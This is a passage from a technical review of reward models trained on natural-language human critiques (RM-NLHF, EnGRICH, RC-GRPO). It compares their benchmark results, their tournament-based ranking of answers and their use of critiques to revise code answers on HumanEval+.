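The other comparisons control for more variables. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* trained two policies for 100 steps, one with RM-NLHF and one with its verdict-only counterpart. Four outside models judged the answers to Arena Hard prompts. On average, they preferred the RM-NLHF policy in 52.3% of cases and the verdict-only policy in 39.4%. The margin ranged from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro as judge to about 5.5 points with Qwen3-Max. The RM-NLHF policy also wrote shorter answers, so a preference for longer answers can't explain its lead. Wang, Liu and colleagues report a 7% gain in creative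 writing from RC-GRPO.

*EnGRICH* trained the same small policy, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with four reward models built on Gemma3-12B.

| Test of the policy | No further training | Outcome reward | RC-GRPO | RM-NLHF | EnGRICH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 84.8 | 83.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 | 87.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (general requests) | 39.6 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Arena Hard v2 (creative writing) | 15.2 | 19.2 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 21.4 |

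Three of the four reward models made the policy slightly worse at following explicit instructions, and the fourth, EnGRICH, made it better. The scores for RC-GRPO and RM-NLHF are too close to those for the outcome reward to be evidence that human critiques help. EnGRICH's lead is larger, but the paper gives only one score for each policy, and the doubts about where EnGRICH's advantage comes from apply here too.

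These reward models can only compare answers, so both RM-NLHF and EnGRICH rank each group of eight answers through a tournament in which an answer drops out after two losses. This takes 14 or 15 comparisons, instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. In EnGRICH's version, the winner gets a reward of 1, the last answer gets 0 and the others fall in between. Even eight equally good answers therefore get different rewards, and the policy learns from whatever small or accidental preferences decided the matches.

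In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, judges that gave only a verdict usually trained better policies than judges that reasoned. However, the reasoning judges had learned from an outcome reward, which didn't check their reasons. Supervising the reasons may remove that disadvantage. The policy experiments with RM-NLHF and EnGRICH can't show whether it does, because every baseline also writes a critique.

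A critique can also help directly, as an instruction for revising an answer. In a test of RM-NLHF, the base model wrote several answers to each problem. The reward model picked the best two and criticised them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote a final answer, changing only what the critique called for. On HumanEval+, a set of 164 programming problems, the final answers solved 87.2% of the problems with RM-NLHF and 82.3% with the verdict-only reward model.

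Most of that difference seems to come from choosing better answers. When each reward model only picked the best of eight answers, RM-NLHF solved 86.0% of the problems and the verdict-only model solved 75.0%. The base model averaged 77.1% without any selection, slightly more than the verdict-only model. Adding a critique and a revision raised RM-NLHF's score by about one point and the verdict-only model's by seven. The verdict-only model's weaker choices left more errors for Gemini to repair, and Gemini could repair many of them even when the critique came from a model that had never learned from human critiques.
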